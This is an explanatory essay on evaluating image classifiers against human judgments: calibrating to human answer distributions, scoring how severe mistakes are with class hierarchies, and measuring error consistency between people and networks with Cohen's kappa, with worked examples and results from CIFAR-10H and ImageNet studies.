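Researchers normally fit the temperature to hard labels. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared this with fitting it to the distribution of human answers in CIFAR-10H. They used 5,000 images to fit the corrections and the other 5,000 to test them. Their calibration error compares a model's confidence in its first guess with how often a randomly drawn human answer agrees with that guess. The table gives their results for a ResNet-50 with 97.3% accuracy and a vision transformer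 with 98.1%.

| Correction | Can change the order | ResNet-50: calibration error | ResNet-50: cross-entropy against people | Transformer: calibration error | Transformer: cross-entropy against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.97% | 0.692 | 4.99% | 0.678 |
| Temperature, fitted to majority labels | No | 4.29% | 0.363 | 4.48% | 0.346 |
| Temperature, fitted to human answers | No | 1.51% | 0.293 | 0.85% | 0.278 |
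| Matrix, fitted to majority labels | Yes | 4.46% | 0.395 | 4.70% | 0.394 |
| Matrix, fitted to human answers | Yes | 1.25% | 0.271 | 0.72% | 0.255 |

Fitting to majority labels gave the ResNet-50 a temperature of 2.03, while fitting to human answers gave 3.18. Under majority labels, a picture that 60% of people call a cat counts as certainly a cat, so fitting to them leaves the model too confident on disputed pictures. When the researchers fitted the more flexible matrix to majority labels, it did slightly worse than a single temperature, so the main problem was the choice of target. The correction also needed very little human data, since the ResNet-50's error was about 1.5% with either one randomly drawn human answer per image or all 51 or so.

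Most of the mismatch with people, as measured by cross-entropy, was a matter of confidence. The lowest score any model could get is the entropy of the CIFAR-10H answers, about 0.15. The uncorrected ResNet-50 scored about 0.54 above that, and dividing its logits by a single number removed about 0.40 of the excess without changing any ranking. The matrix removed only another 0.02. The transformer's results were almost the same. Some of the remaining excess may be due to wrong rankings, since one matrix for all images can't correct ranking errors specific to one image.

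A drop in cross-entropy is therefore not enough to show that a model's ranking has become more human-like. Second-best accuracy can provide that evidence because changing the temperature doesn't affect it. It rose by about 5% on average when Peterson and colleagues trained networks on human answers.

Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, also found a difference in the order of guesses after adjusting for confidence. They raised a network's probabilities to a fitted power and rescaled them, which is equivalent to temperature scaling. They also fitted a model from psychology to the human answers. It used the same network's features but compared each picture with the average member of each category. Its second-best accuracy was 3% higher than the network's, so the network's features contained some information about people's second choices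 that its own ranking lacked.

The same separation appears in language tasks. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) used pairs of sentences for which 100 people had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. It scored the language model RoBERTa on how often it ranked all three answers in the same order as people did. Temperature scaling cut the model's ordinary calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but the ranking score stayed at 0.62. The model's first guess matched the majority on 74% of the pairs, so when the first guess was right, the other two answers were also in the right order about 84% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

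Baan and colleagues also showed that ordinary calibration is the wrong goal when people disagree. A model that exactly reproduced the share of people who chose each label would always agree with the majority, but its average confidence would be well below 100%. On their data, such a model had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than RoBERTa's.

Ushio and colleagues found that order also matters for estimating the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve. Here, the order is that of the pictures, not of the classes for one picture. In a task with two classes, such as animals and vehicles, each picture has one soft label, the probability that it shows an animal. These soft labels may be distorted, for example by being too close to 0.5. Isotonic calibration sorts the pictures by soft label, then replaces the soft labels with the non-decreasing sequence that best fits the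 hard labels (animal or vehicle).

If the distortion keeps the pictures in the right order, the estimate approaches the true Bayes error as the number of pictures grows. The guarantee depends on that order, with some allowance for random noise, because the method can stretch or squeeze the values but can't reorder the pictures.

Soft labels can be perfectly calibrated and still give the wrong error rate for the best possible classifier. Suppose half the pictures show animals, half show vehicles and all are easy to recognise. If every picture's soft label gives "animal" a probability of 0.5, the labels are perfectly calibrated, because half the pictures do show animals. But they imply that the best classifier would be wrong half the time, when its true error rate is zero.

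### When people have no clear second answer

The definition of second-best accuracy doesn't say how to score images that everyone put in the same class, for which there is no second answer. Battleday and colleagues report that these were about 34% of the CIFAR-10H images. A program that ranks the classes by how many people chose them will find nine tied at zero and may return whichever comes first in its list, such as "airplane". A model would match that arbitrary class about one time in nine, so even a model that matched people's second choice on all the other images would score only about 70%. If the researchers left out the unanimous images, the same model would score 100%. Second-best accuracies from different studies are comparable only if the studies treated unanimous images the same way.

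Ties also occur when people do disagree. If 49 people say "cat", one says "dog" and one says "deer", either "dog" or "deer" could count as the second answer. Baan and colleagues note that ties make several rankings correct, but do not settle how to score them. On many images, only one or two people chose the second answer, and some of them may have clicked it by mistake.

When two labels are nearly tied, their order is unstable even with more votes. Suppose 12% of all people would call a picture a dog and 8% would call it a deer. In a sample of 51 people, "deer" would get more votes than "dog" about one time in five, and the two would tie about one time in ten. The order of first and second place can be just as unstable. If 26 people say "cat" and 25 say "dog", one changed vote reverses the order, and a model with "dog" as its second guess would be scored wrong instead of right. *Understanding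 Model Calibration* (2025) makes the general point that comparing a model with the human distribution takes many answers per item.

Comparing complete rankings would make these problems worse. On most CIFAR-10H images, people's answers fall into one or two classes, and even the most disputed images seldom draw answers in more than five. A model gives every class some probability, so most of its ranking has no human answers to compare with. When Battleday and colleagues compared full rankings, they set all model probabilities below 0.04 to zero, because 0.04 corresponds to two answers out of 50.

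They also estimated the human–human ceiling for full rankings by repeatedly splitting each image's answers in half. Second-best accuracy needs a similar ceiling, preferably calculated only on images where several people chose the same second answer. If two groups of people agreed on the second answer for 80% of those images, a model that scored 78% would be close to human agreement.

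## Plausible mistakes, near misses and costly mistakes

Researchers sometimes call a mistake "better" because people would make it too (a plausible mistake), but often they mean that the wrong class is close in meaning to the right one (a near miss) or that the mistake does little harm. Confusing two similar breeds of dog is a better mistake in all three senses, but other mistakes are better in only some of them.

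| Mistake | Close in meaning? | Would people make it? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuvasz called a Great Pyrenees (both large white dogs) | Yes | Yes, unless they know breeds | Rarely |
| Chihuahua called a Great Dane | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Round loaf called a stone | No | Yes, in a poor photograph | Rarely |
| Pedestrian called a signpost | No | Seldom in daylight, more easily in fog | Possibly fatal |
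| Melanoma called a harmless mole | Yes | Yes, without medical training | Possibly fatal |

It is easy to confuse a near miss with a harmless mistake. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) starts with harm, noting that a self-driving car that mistakes a lamppost for a tree has a smaller problem than one that mistakes a person for a tree. But the paper then measures mistakes by distance in a hierarchy of meanings. People and trees are both living things and lampposts are not, so the lamppost mistake is worse by that measure.

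### Measuring distance in a tree

The usual hierarchy is WordNet, a database of English words that arranges nouns by what is a kind of what. ImageNet's classes come from it. The lowest common ancestor of two classes is the most specific category that contains both, and mistake severity is the height of that ancestor, counted in steps down to the furthest class below it. Here is a much simplified tree, with heights in brackets:

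- thing (3)
  - animal (2)
    - dog (1): kuvasz, Great Pyrenees
    - cat (1): tabby, Siamese
  - vehicle (2)
    - truck (1): fire engine, garbage truck
    - boat (1): canoe, speedboat

If the picture shows a kuvasz, the answer "Great Pyrenees" has a severity of 1, "tabby" has 2 and "garbage truck" has 3. This tree splits in two at every level, so each extra point of severity doubles the number of classes that the model could have confused.

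Researchers average these heights in two ways. Average mistake severity covers only wrong answers. Hierarchical distance@1 covers all images and counts a correct answer as zero, so it equals the error rate multiplied by the average mistake severity.

Bertinetto and colleagues plotted the error rate and the severity of mistakes for well-known networks on ImageNet. The error rate had fallen a great deal over the years, but the distribution of severities had hardly changed. They concluded that mistakes had become rarer but were "equally likely to be absurd or catastrophic" when they occurred. That conclusion goes further than their measurements, which were of distance in WordNet, not absurdity or catastrophe. The result helps explain why the organisers of the ImageNet competition had stopped using a hierarchical score years earlier, after finding that it ranked entries in the same order as top-1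 and top-5 error. If severity barely differs between models, a hierarchical score averaged over all images mostly follows the error rate.

Severity scores from different trees aren't comparable. With ordinary training, the network Bertinetto and colleagues tested had an average severity of 6.97 on a large subset of ImageNet, whose tree has a height of 13. On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs with an eight-level biological tree, its average was 2.43. Garg, Sani and Anand point out in *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) that most classes in the ImageNet tree have no other class within a height of 1. Any mistake on those classes therefore scores at least 2.

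### Why the average can mislead

A model can improve its average severity by making more mistakes. Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, imagine a model that makes $m$ mistakes with a total severity of $d_h$. A second model makes all of those and $n$ more, which add $d_l$ to the total. Then

$$\frac{d_h + d_l}{m+n} < \frac{d_h}{m} \quad\text{whenever}\quad \frac{d_l}{n} < \frac{d_h}{m}.$$

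The average falls if the extra mistakes are milder than the existing ones. Four invented models, each tested on 1,000 images, show this effect.

| Model | Mistakes at height 1 | At height 2 | At height 3 | All mistakes | Average severity | Hierarchical distance@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 | 1.90 | 0.190 |
| B | 140 | 30 | 30 | 200 | 1.45 | 0.290 |
| C | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 | 1.50 | 0.150 |
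| D | 5 | 5 | 50 | 60 | 2.75 | 0.165 |

Model B makes all of model A's mistakes plus 100 mild ones, yet it has the lowest average severity of the four models. Only model C improves on A, with the same total number of mistakes but 20 fewer of the worst ones.

Karthik and colleagues recommend hierarchical distance@1 instead, which ranks B last. But it also ranks D above A, although D makes 50 of the worst mistakes and A makes 30. Garg and colleagues object that every correct answer adds a zero to the average, so a model can score well simply by making few mistakes.

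The problem with average severity also arises with real networks. Bertinetto and colleagues trained a network on iNaturalist with soft labels that gave some probability to related species. In one setting, the average severity of a mistake fell from 2.43 to 2.10 while the error rate rose from 44.0% to 55.5%, which they described as a trade-off. For every 1,000 images, the number of mistakes rose from 440 to 555, and their total severity rose from about 1,070 to about 1,160. When Karthik and colleagues counted the mistakes at each level of severity for networks trained this way, they found many more mild mistakes and about as many severe ones as before.

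Extra mild mistakes can't be the whole explanation, though. Every mistake scores at least 1, so 115 additional mistakes should have raised the total by at least 115, but it rose by only about 90. Some of the original mistakes must therefore have become milder, or disappeared while milder ones appeared on other images.

Reporting the number of mistakes at each level, as in the table, solves this problem. Comparing average severity is also fair when two models make the same number of mistakes. Garg and colleagues' training method left the error rate on iNaturalist at 36.4% and lowered average severity from 2.39 to 2.28, a small but real gain. On the ImageNet subset, average severity fell only from 7.05 to 7.03.

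*Hierarchical Deep Learning for Diatom Image Classification* (2025) compares two classifiers of diatoms, which are single-celled algae. Each misidentified the species in 67 of 219 images. The one that had learned the biological hierarchy chose a species from the right genus in 62 of its 67 mistakes, compared with 45 for the other. It chose one outside the right order, a much broader group, 3 times, compared with 18 for the other. The test set is small, but the difference is large and isn't due to the error rate, which was the same for both.

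Average severity is still used, although it favours models that make more but milder mistakes, a known criticism that *Hier-COS* (2025) repeats. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025) reports it alongside counts of mistakes at each level. CLIP matches pictures with written descriptions, and descriptions that took the hierarchy into account led to fewer highly severe mistakes on four of five datasets. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) extends the measure to models that answer questions about pictures in words. It counts how many ranks one must climb from the right answer to reach a group that also contains the model's answer. For a picture of a frog, the wrong frog family scores 1 and "mouse" scores 3.

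### Two audits of ImageNet

Distance in WordNet is at best a rough guide to what people would confuse. Some of its entries are misplaced. *The LLM Bottleneck* (2025) notes that WordNet puts the indigo bunting among the finches, although the bird belongs to the cardinal family. WordNet also puts "tusker", a colloquial word for an elephant, directly under "mammal", far from the African elephant. Even a flawless hierarchy of meanings would not record which things look alike, so human judgments are needed to find out which mistakes are plausible.

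*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) compared 72 models with five people, all members of the research team. The five practised on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, wrote a guide to the difficult ones and labelled 2,000 images, half from ImageNet and half from a newer test set collected in the same way. They could look at 100 example photographs of each class. The researchers accepted any class that a picture showed, not just the official label.

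On the ImageNet half, the five people scored between 91.9% and 97.3%, and the best model scored 95.5%. On pictures of objects alone, all five people scored higher than that model, with 97.0% to 99.1% compared with its 95.0%. The people did worse on animals, especially dogs. All five missed the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models missed the same 27 images, 19 of which showed objects, including a cup and a nail. Only two images were missed by every person and every model, and both contained dogs.

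When these careful, trained people made mistakes, they mostly confused similar animals, while the models also failed on objects that people found easy. People without the training would probably do worse on breeds. A model that never confuses two terrier breeds is more accurate than most people, but less like them in that respect.

Two years later, *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) examined all 676 apparent mistakes that a large vision transformer made on about 20,000 ImageNet images. A panel of five researchers reviewed the images, discussed disagreements and sometimes investigated what an image showed. In one case, the model had labelled an ordinary-looking yellow car "taxi". The panel recognised a bridge in the background, worked out which city it was in and found that taxis there looked just like that car.

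In 298 cases (44%), the panel decided that the model was right, the picture was unclear or the official label was wrong. The paper's title refers to one of these, a photograph of unbaked bagels labelled "dough". The panel rated 41% of the 378 real mistakes as major, meaning that a person who understood the classes would find them obviously wrong. In one of these, the model labelled oddly shaped pieces of dough "jigsaw puzzle". Confusing a kuvasz with a Great Pyrenees, two similar dog breeds, counted as minor. A second, slightly more accurate model made 249 real mistakes, of which 36% were major, but the difference between the two percentages was not statistically significant.

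The 41% is the panel's estimate of the share of mistakes that most people would not make, though it is usually taken as the share itself. The reviewers saw the model's answer and the accepted labels before judging, and nobody measured how many people would have given the same wrong answer unprompted. CIFAR-10H's human response distributions would allow that measurement for its own images.

The audit also found near misses that were implausible, and plausible mistakes between classes that are far apart in WordNet. In 78% of the real mistakes, the model had confused one thing with something similar, and 41% of the real mistakes were major. At least 19% must have been both, so a model can mistake a thing for something similar and still be obviously wrong. "Goblet" and "vase" are four steps apart in WordNet, but the panel considered the difference between them a fine one. One picture labelled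 "syringe" also showed a chinchilla. ImageNet has no class for chinchillas, and the model answered "hamster". In WordNet, a hamster is about as far from a syringe as an answer can be, but anyone who sees the picture will understand the mistake.

Some recent work still uses the distance between two classes to judge whether confusing them is plausible. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026) describes 1,843 confusions between cats and dogs as "non-human" errors and 2,437 confusions within either species as "human-like". These labels may be reasonable for sharp photographs, but people do mistake cats for dogs in blurry ones. Few people would mistake a Chihuahua for a Great Dane in any photograph, yet that error would count as "human-like" because both are dogs.

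### Have mistakes become milder?

Bertinetto and colleagues found almost no change in the severity of mistakes as accuracy rose, whereas *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* reports a marked fall in the share of severe mistakes. The results need not conflict, because the two studies measure severity differently. The later study sorted ImageNet's classes into 161 groups that an untrained person could reasonably confuse, and treated mistakes within a group as minor. It also set aside mistakes with other explanations, such as a second object in the picture. It therefore uses "severe" to mean something closer to "implausible" than to "distant in WordNet".

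It also removed faulty labels first, which may matter more. One picture labeled "ox" also shows a barn and a fence. A model that answers "barn" is right but is scored as wrong, and the mistake counts as severe by tree distance. Missing labels of this kind explained up to 60% of apparent errors, and a growing share as models improved. They could keep average severity high even while the real mistakes became milder. Neither study tested this, but it seems a likely part of the explanation. The later study also included newer networks, and for man-made objects the share of severe mistakes fell about three times as fast once top-1 accuracy passed 80%.

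ImageNet's labels are worse than early audits suggested. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had seven trained annotators review all 50,000 validation images with suggestions from models. They found that about 12% of the official labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show none of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images had more than one correct label.

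The new labels changed some models' scores far more than others'. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's labels, stayed at about 91%. Any comparison of how severe models' mistakes are that uses the official labels will therefore count many of GPT-5.4's correct answers as mistakes, some of them severe.

The new labels are least certain for the nearest misses. Volkov and colleagues' annotators were not wildlife experts. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), which reports an earlier stage of the project, left out most wild animals because their species were hard to label.

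### Harm needs its own scale

Height in a tree is also symmetric, so calling a melanoma a harmless mole scores the same as the reverse. *Risk-Calibrated Learning* (2026) identifies this as a basic limitation of tree distance in medicine. Missing a cancer can kill the patient, while a false alarm usually leads to further tests.

A class tree designed to reflect how serious mistakes are can partly capture their severity. *HemaHier* (Bozorgpour et al., 2026) sorts mistakes about bone-marrow cells by clinical severity, from the mildest, placing a cell one stage too early or too late in its development, to the worst, assigning it to the wrong family of cells. For skin lesions, *H$^2$EDL* (2026) measures how far down the tree the first wrong branch occurs, counting only wrong answers. If the first branch separates malignant from benign, this measure identifies the dangerous confusions, but not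 whether a malignant lesion was classified as benign or the reverse.

Decision theory has an older and more direct solution, which Karthik and colleagues revived for neural networks. Give each possible mistake a cost, and choose the answer with the lowest expected cost instead of the most probable one. If $C_{k,j}$ is the cost of answering $k$ when the truth is $j$, and $p_j$ is the model's probability for $j$, the expected cost of answering $k$ is

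$$R(k) = \sum_j C_{k,j}\, p_j.$$

Karthik and colleagues used heights in the tree as costs. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.4 to garbage truck, 0.3 to kuvasz and 0.3 to Great Pyrenees. In the small tree above, the expected cost of answering "garbage truck" is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and that of answering "kuvasz" is 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.5. The rule therefore selects "kuvasz" over "garbage truck", although the truck is more probable.

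They also proved that when the costs come from a tree, the rule never changes the answer if one class has a probability above 0.5. Modern networks are usually that confident, so the rule made the mistakes in their first guesses only marginally less severe. It affected the order of the remaining guesses much more.

That proof doesn't cover penalties based on harm, which can be as lopsided as the situation requires. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 for taking a pedestrian for a signpost and 1 for taking a signpost for a pedestrian, which makes the car brake for nothing. If the model gives "pedestrian" a probability of only 0.05, answering "signpost" has an expected penalty of 50 and answering "pedestrian" has one of 0.95, so the car should brake. This works only if the model's small probabilities are trustworthy and someone has chosen sensible penalties. Even then, the system will take many signposts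 for pedestrians, including some that nearly everyone would recognise. It will do less harm, but make more mistakes and less plausible ones.

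## Whether people and models fail on the same inputs

A person and a model with the same accuracy and equally mild mistakes may still fail on different pictures. Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues proposed in 2020, measures the extent to which two deciders fail on the same inputs. A decider can be a person, a network or anything else that gives each input an answer. The measure uses only whether each answer was right, so two wrong answers to the same input count as agreement even if one is "dog" and the other "truck".

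### From shared errors to kappa

The calculation starts with the observed overlap, the share of inputs on which both deciders are right or both are wrong. A high overlap doesn't by itself show that they make the same mistakes. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) point out in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* that two deciders that are each right 95% of the time must overlap on at least 90% of inputs, even if they never fail together.

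The overlap therefore needs comparing with what chance would produce. If one decider has accuracy $a$, the other has accuracy $b$ and their errors are independent, both are right on a share $ab$ of the inputs and both are wrong on a share $(1-a)(1-b)$. The expected overlap is

$$c_{\mathrm{exp}} = ab + (1-a)(1-b).$$

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960 that social scientists and doctors use to measure agreement between human raters, applied to these right-or-wrong records:

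$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}} - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1 - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}$$

The numerator is how much the overlap exceeds chance, and the denominator is the most it could exceed chance. Kappa is 1 if the deciders fail on exactly the same inputs, 0 if they share as many errors as chance predicts, and negative if they share fewer.

Suppose a person and a model classify the same 100 images, and the person gets 10 wrong and the model gets 20 wrong. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2 images and both to be right on 72, for an expected overlap of 0.74. The table shows how kappa changes as they share more errors.

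| Shared errors | Only the person wrong | Only the model wrong | Both right | Observed overlap | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 70 | 0.70 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 72 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 13 | 77 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 80 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

With seven shared errors, kappa is 0.10/0.26, or about 0.38. Each further shared error adds nearly 0.08, so a single image can noticeably change the result.

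The last row is the best this pair can do. The model has failed on every image that the person failed on, but it has ten more errors, and the person got all of those images right. In general, two deciders must disagree on at least a share $|a-b|$ of the inputs, so the observed overlap can't exceed $1-|a-b|$. Putting that limit into the formula for kappa gives, when $a$ is the higher accuracy,

$$\kappa_{\max} = \frac{2b(1-a)}{a+b-2ab}.$$

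If a person is right 80% of the time, their highest possible kappa with a model is 0.29 when the model is right 40% of the time, 1 when it is right 80% of the time, and 0.35 when it is right 95% of the time. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that kappa is zero when exactly one of the two deciders makes no errors. If neither makes any errors, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

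Klein and colleagues also explain kappa in terms of copying. Suppose a model copies the person's result (right or wrong) on a share $c$ of the images, and on the rest is right or wrong at random, with the same accuracy as the person. The observed overlap is then $c + (1-c)\,c_{\mathrm{exp}}$, and substituting this into the formula gives $\kappa = c$. Copying on 40% of the images, for example, would produce a kappa of 0.4.

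When the person and the model differ in accuracy, kappa equals the copied share multiplied by a factor that depends on how their accuracies differ. In the example with seven shared errors, the factor is 0.69 and the copied share is 0.56, so a kappa of 0.38 understates how often the model's result follows the person's. The factor also depends on who copies whom. If the person were copying the model, the copied share would be 0.31. The factor is 1, and kappa equals the copied share, when whichever one is being copied is right exactly half the time. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models of differing accuracy on images that people get right about as often as wrong.

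### Sixteen networks and ten people

Geirhos and colleagues first applied the measure to sixteen convolutional networks, the standard type of image classifier at the time, and ten people. They used three sets of altered images:

- 1,280 cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another (the shape counts as the right answer)
- 160 edge images, which look like line drawings
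- 160 silhouettes, with the object filled in black

Each person saw an image for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car or chair. The networks had all learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes instead, so the researchers averaged each network's probabilities for all the dog breeds to get its probability for "dog", and did the same for the other categories.

On all three sets, the networks agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another. The networks' average kappa ranged from 0.48 to 0.67 across the sets, while the average between two people on the cue-conflict images was 0.33. The two networks that agreed most, with a kappa of 0.79, had different designs, one with 121 layers and the other with 18.

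Kappa between networks and people was close to zero on the cue-conflict and edge images and somewhat higher on silhouettes. On the cue-conflict images, it was 0.068 for ResNet-50 and 0.080 for AlexNet, the 2012 competition winner. CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections, had a kappa of 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50, although its designers had called it the best current model of the part of the primate brain that recognises objects. Networks that did better on ImageNet agreed more with people on silhouettes, but not on the other two sets.

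Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very probably use different strategies. They may be right, but the low scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because people were far more accurate than the networks on two of the sets, so the highest possible kappa there was low. The last column of this table applies the formula to the average accuracies that Geirhos and colleagues report.

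| Images | People's accuracy | ResNet-50's accuracy | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Edges | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Silhouettes | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

On edge images, ResNet-50 could not have scored much above zero, no matter which images it got wrong. Even the most accurate network on that set, with an accuracy of 0.38, could have scored only about 0.17. On cue-conflict images, ResNet-50 scored 0.068, more than half of its maximum possible score of 0.12. The network and a person were both right on about 16 of every 100 of these images, compared with 14 expected by chance and a maximum of 18. Networks and people agreed most on the set that allowed a high score.

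The agreement between networks is more secure, since they were about equally accurate and the limit hardly affects them. The networks' poor accuracy on line drawings is also a real difference from people, but an ordinary accuracy score already shows it. Ordinary photographs avoid the mismatch because people and networks did about equally well on them, and Geirhos and colleagues found the gap between people and networks just as wide on these. However, only two people classified those photographs, and both they and the networks made few errors to compare.

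### What larger training sets changed

In a much larger comparison in 2021, Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, collecting 85,120 human answers in a darkened laboratory. Five of the sets were sketches, edge images, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and photographs repainted in the style of a painting. The other twelve contained photographs altered by, for example, adding noise, lowering the contrast, blurring or rotating them. Between four and ten people saw the same images in each set. The analysis left out unaltered images. It also left out conditions in which people were right less than 20% of the time, because guesses have no pattern for a model to match. A model's score is its kappa averaged over people, then over strengths of distortion, then over sets.

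Some of the models were trained on hundreds of times as many images as ImageNet contains. The researchers released their test as a software package, *modelvshuman*, whose leaderboard includes later models such as ViT-22B. The table gives some of the results, with human averages from *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026).

| Decider | Training images | Accuracy | Observed overlap with people | Kappa with people |
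|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 million | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| BiT-M (ResNet-101) | 14 million | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| SWSL (ResNeXt-101) | 940 million | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| ViT-22B | 4 billion | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.26 |
| People | – | 0.72 | – | 0.43 |

Noisy Student shows why the correction for chance matters. Of the original 52 models, it had the highest observed overlap with people, yet its kappa was lower than ResNet-50's. The overlap was high mainly because the model and people were both usually right.

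Across the 52 models, larger training sets went with higher kappas, and this was the clearest effect in a regression that explained about half of the variation. Transformers also had slightly higher kappas than convolutional networks. Training with or without labels made no significant difference overall. More data was not sufficient, however, as Noisy Student shows. A version of ViT-22B that takes larger images also scored only 0.281, the same as CLIP, despite training on ten times as many images.

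Geirhos and colleagues tried to find out why CLIP did so well. CLIP learns to match images with text from the web, so its success might have come from better labels. They had CLIP relabel ImageNet and trained a new ResNet-50 on those labels, but this brought no strong improvement on any measure. A ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's method also did poorly on most kinds of altered image, so the method seems to have helped only in combination with a transformer.

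The gains were limited to certain kinds of images. On five sets (sketches, silhouettes, edges, cue conflict and blur), accuracy almost perfectly predicted a model's kappa with people, with more accurate models scoring higher. On the other twelve sets, more accurate models did not agree more with people. On sketches, CLIP and SWSL were the first models to agree more with people than with standard networks.

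On the five sets, people were more accurate than the models, so improving a model's accuracy brought it closer to theirs and raised the limit on kappa. On the other twelve, models had already overtaken people, so further progress moved the accuracies apart. The limit on kappa would tend to produce this pattern. It can't fully explain the gains, because independent errors give a kappa of zero however high the limit is, and the better models shared more errors with people than chance predicts. But some of the increase in kappa reflects the closer match in accuracy, which is already visible in the accuracy scores. The limit may also have lowered Noisy Student's kappa, since a model that makes almost no errors on a set must score near zero there.

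To measure the extent of this trade-off, Wolff and colleagues used the recorded human results to search, in each condition, for the sequence of right and wrong answers that would give the highest average kappa. The best possible score on the whole benchmark is 0.674, which requires an accuracy of 0.67. A model with perfect accuracy would score zero. They also raised an OpenCLIP model's score from 0.28 to 0.37 just by blurring the test images, which lowered its accuracy from 0.78 to 0.72, the human average. The closer match in accuracy probably helped, but the blur itself may have helped too, because it roughly reproduces the loss of fine detail in human vision when an image appears for only 200 milliseconds. Blurring also seems to explain most of the apparent advantage of generative classifiers.

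The best possible score is well above the human–human figure of 0.43, so that figure is not a strict ceiling. Suppose three people classify 100 images. They all miss the same ten, and each misses ten more that the others get right. Any two of them share ten of their twenty errors, which gives a kappa of 0.38. A model that missed only the ten images they all missed would agree with each person more closely, with a kappa of 0.62, because it would make none of their individual errors.

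### Images that are hard for everyone

Two deciders can have a high kappa only because some images are easier than others. Suppose everyone gets half of a test set right, and on each image in the other half, both deciders independently have a 50% chance of being right. Each has an accuracy of 0.75. They are both right on all the easy images, and both right or both wrong on half the hard ones, so their observed overlap is 0.75. The expected overlap is 0.625, which gives a kappa of 0.33. Two people scored about the same on the cue-conflict images, even though these deciders' errors on the hard half are independent.

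Meding, Schulze Buschoff, Geirhos and Wichmann examined this problem on ImageNet in *Trivial or impossible*. They trained variants of an 18-layer network, changing one thing at a time, such as the architecture, the learning rate or the order of the data. Kappa between the variants was about 0.7 whatever they changed. They then compared eleven models chosen to be as different as possible, including CLIP, a vision transformer and a network that looks only at small patches of the image. Even for these, 46.0% of the images were "trivial" (essentially all models were right) and 11.5% were "impossible" (essentially all were wrong). Only the remaining 42.5% could distinguish between the models.

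Removing the trivial and impossible images made kappa fall sharply, to near zero for many pairs. The researchers took this as evidence that the images had caused the agreement, and that seemingly similar models had learned different things. The test is less decisive than it seems, because it removes exactly the images on which the models all agreed. With only two models, removing every image that both got right or both got wrong would leave only disagreements, whatever the reason for the original agreement. Using eleven models weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. A measure of difficulty that didn't depend on the same models' answers would give a cleaner test.

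People can tell to some extent which images are hard for networks. When shown one trivial and one impossible image, people with no experience of machine learning picked the one that was easier for a network 81.4% of the time. In a second experiment, eight people described 100 trivial, 100 intermediate and 100 impossible images. Networks did worse on images that had several kinds of object, had no clear main subject or showed the object in an odd way. Their average accuracy was 0.61 for objects shown normally and 0.34 for objects shown very oddly. No single property accounted for the difference, and correcting faulty labels would not remove it.

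The same pattern occurs in medicine. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) reports 823 close-up photographs of skin that every tested model misclassified. If each image had been equally likely to cause an error, there would almost always have been three or fewer. The study lists several possible reasons, including properties of the images, biases from training and the models' shared training data, but a count of shared errors can't distinguish between them.

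Training data seems to matter as well as difficulty. In their 2021 study, Geirhos and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with VGG-16, a different architecture trained on the same images, and with a second ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet pictures redone in the style of paintings.

| Test images | Different architecture, same training images | Same architecture, different training images |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.74 | 0.44 |
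| Repainted photographs | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Edges | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Silhouettes | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Cue conflict | 0.59 | 0.27 |

If fixed differences in difficulty were the only cause of agreement, changing the training images should not have reduced kappa so much. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same images learn the same shortcuts, features that happen to predict the label in the training set but fail elsewhere. Some of the drop could again come from unequal accuracy, especially on the repainted photographs, which resemble the second network's training images. But the results fit Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' finding that changing the training data makes two models' errors differ more than other changes do.

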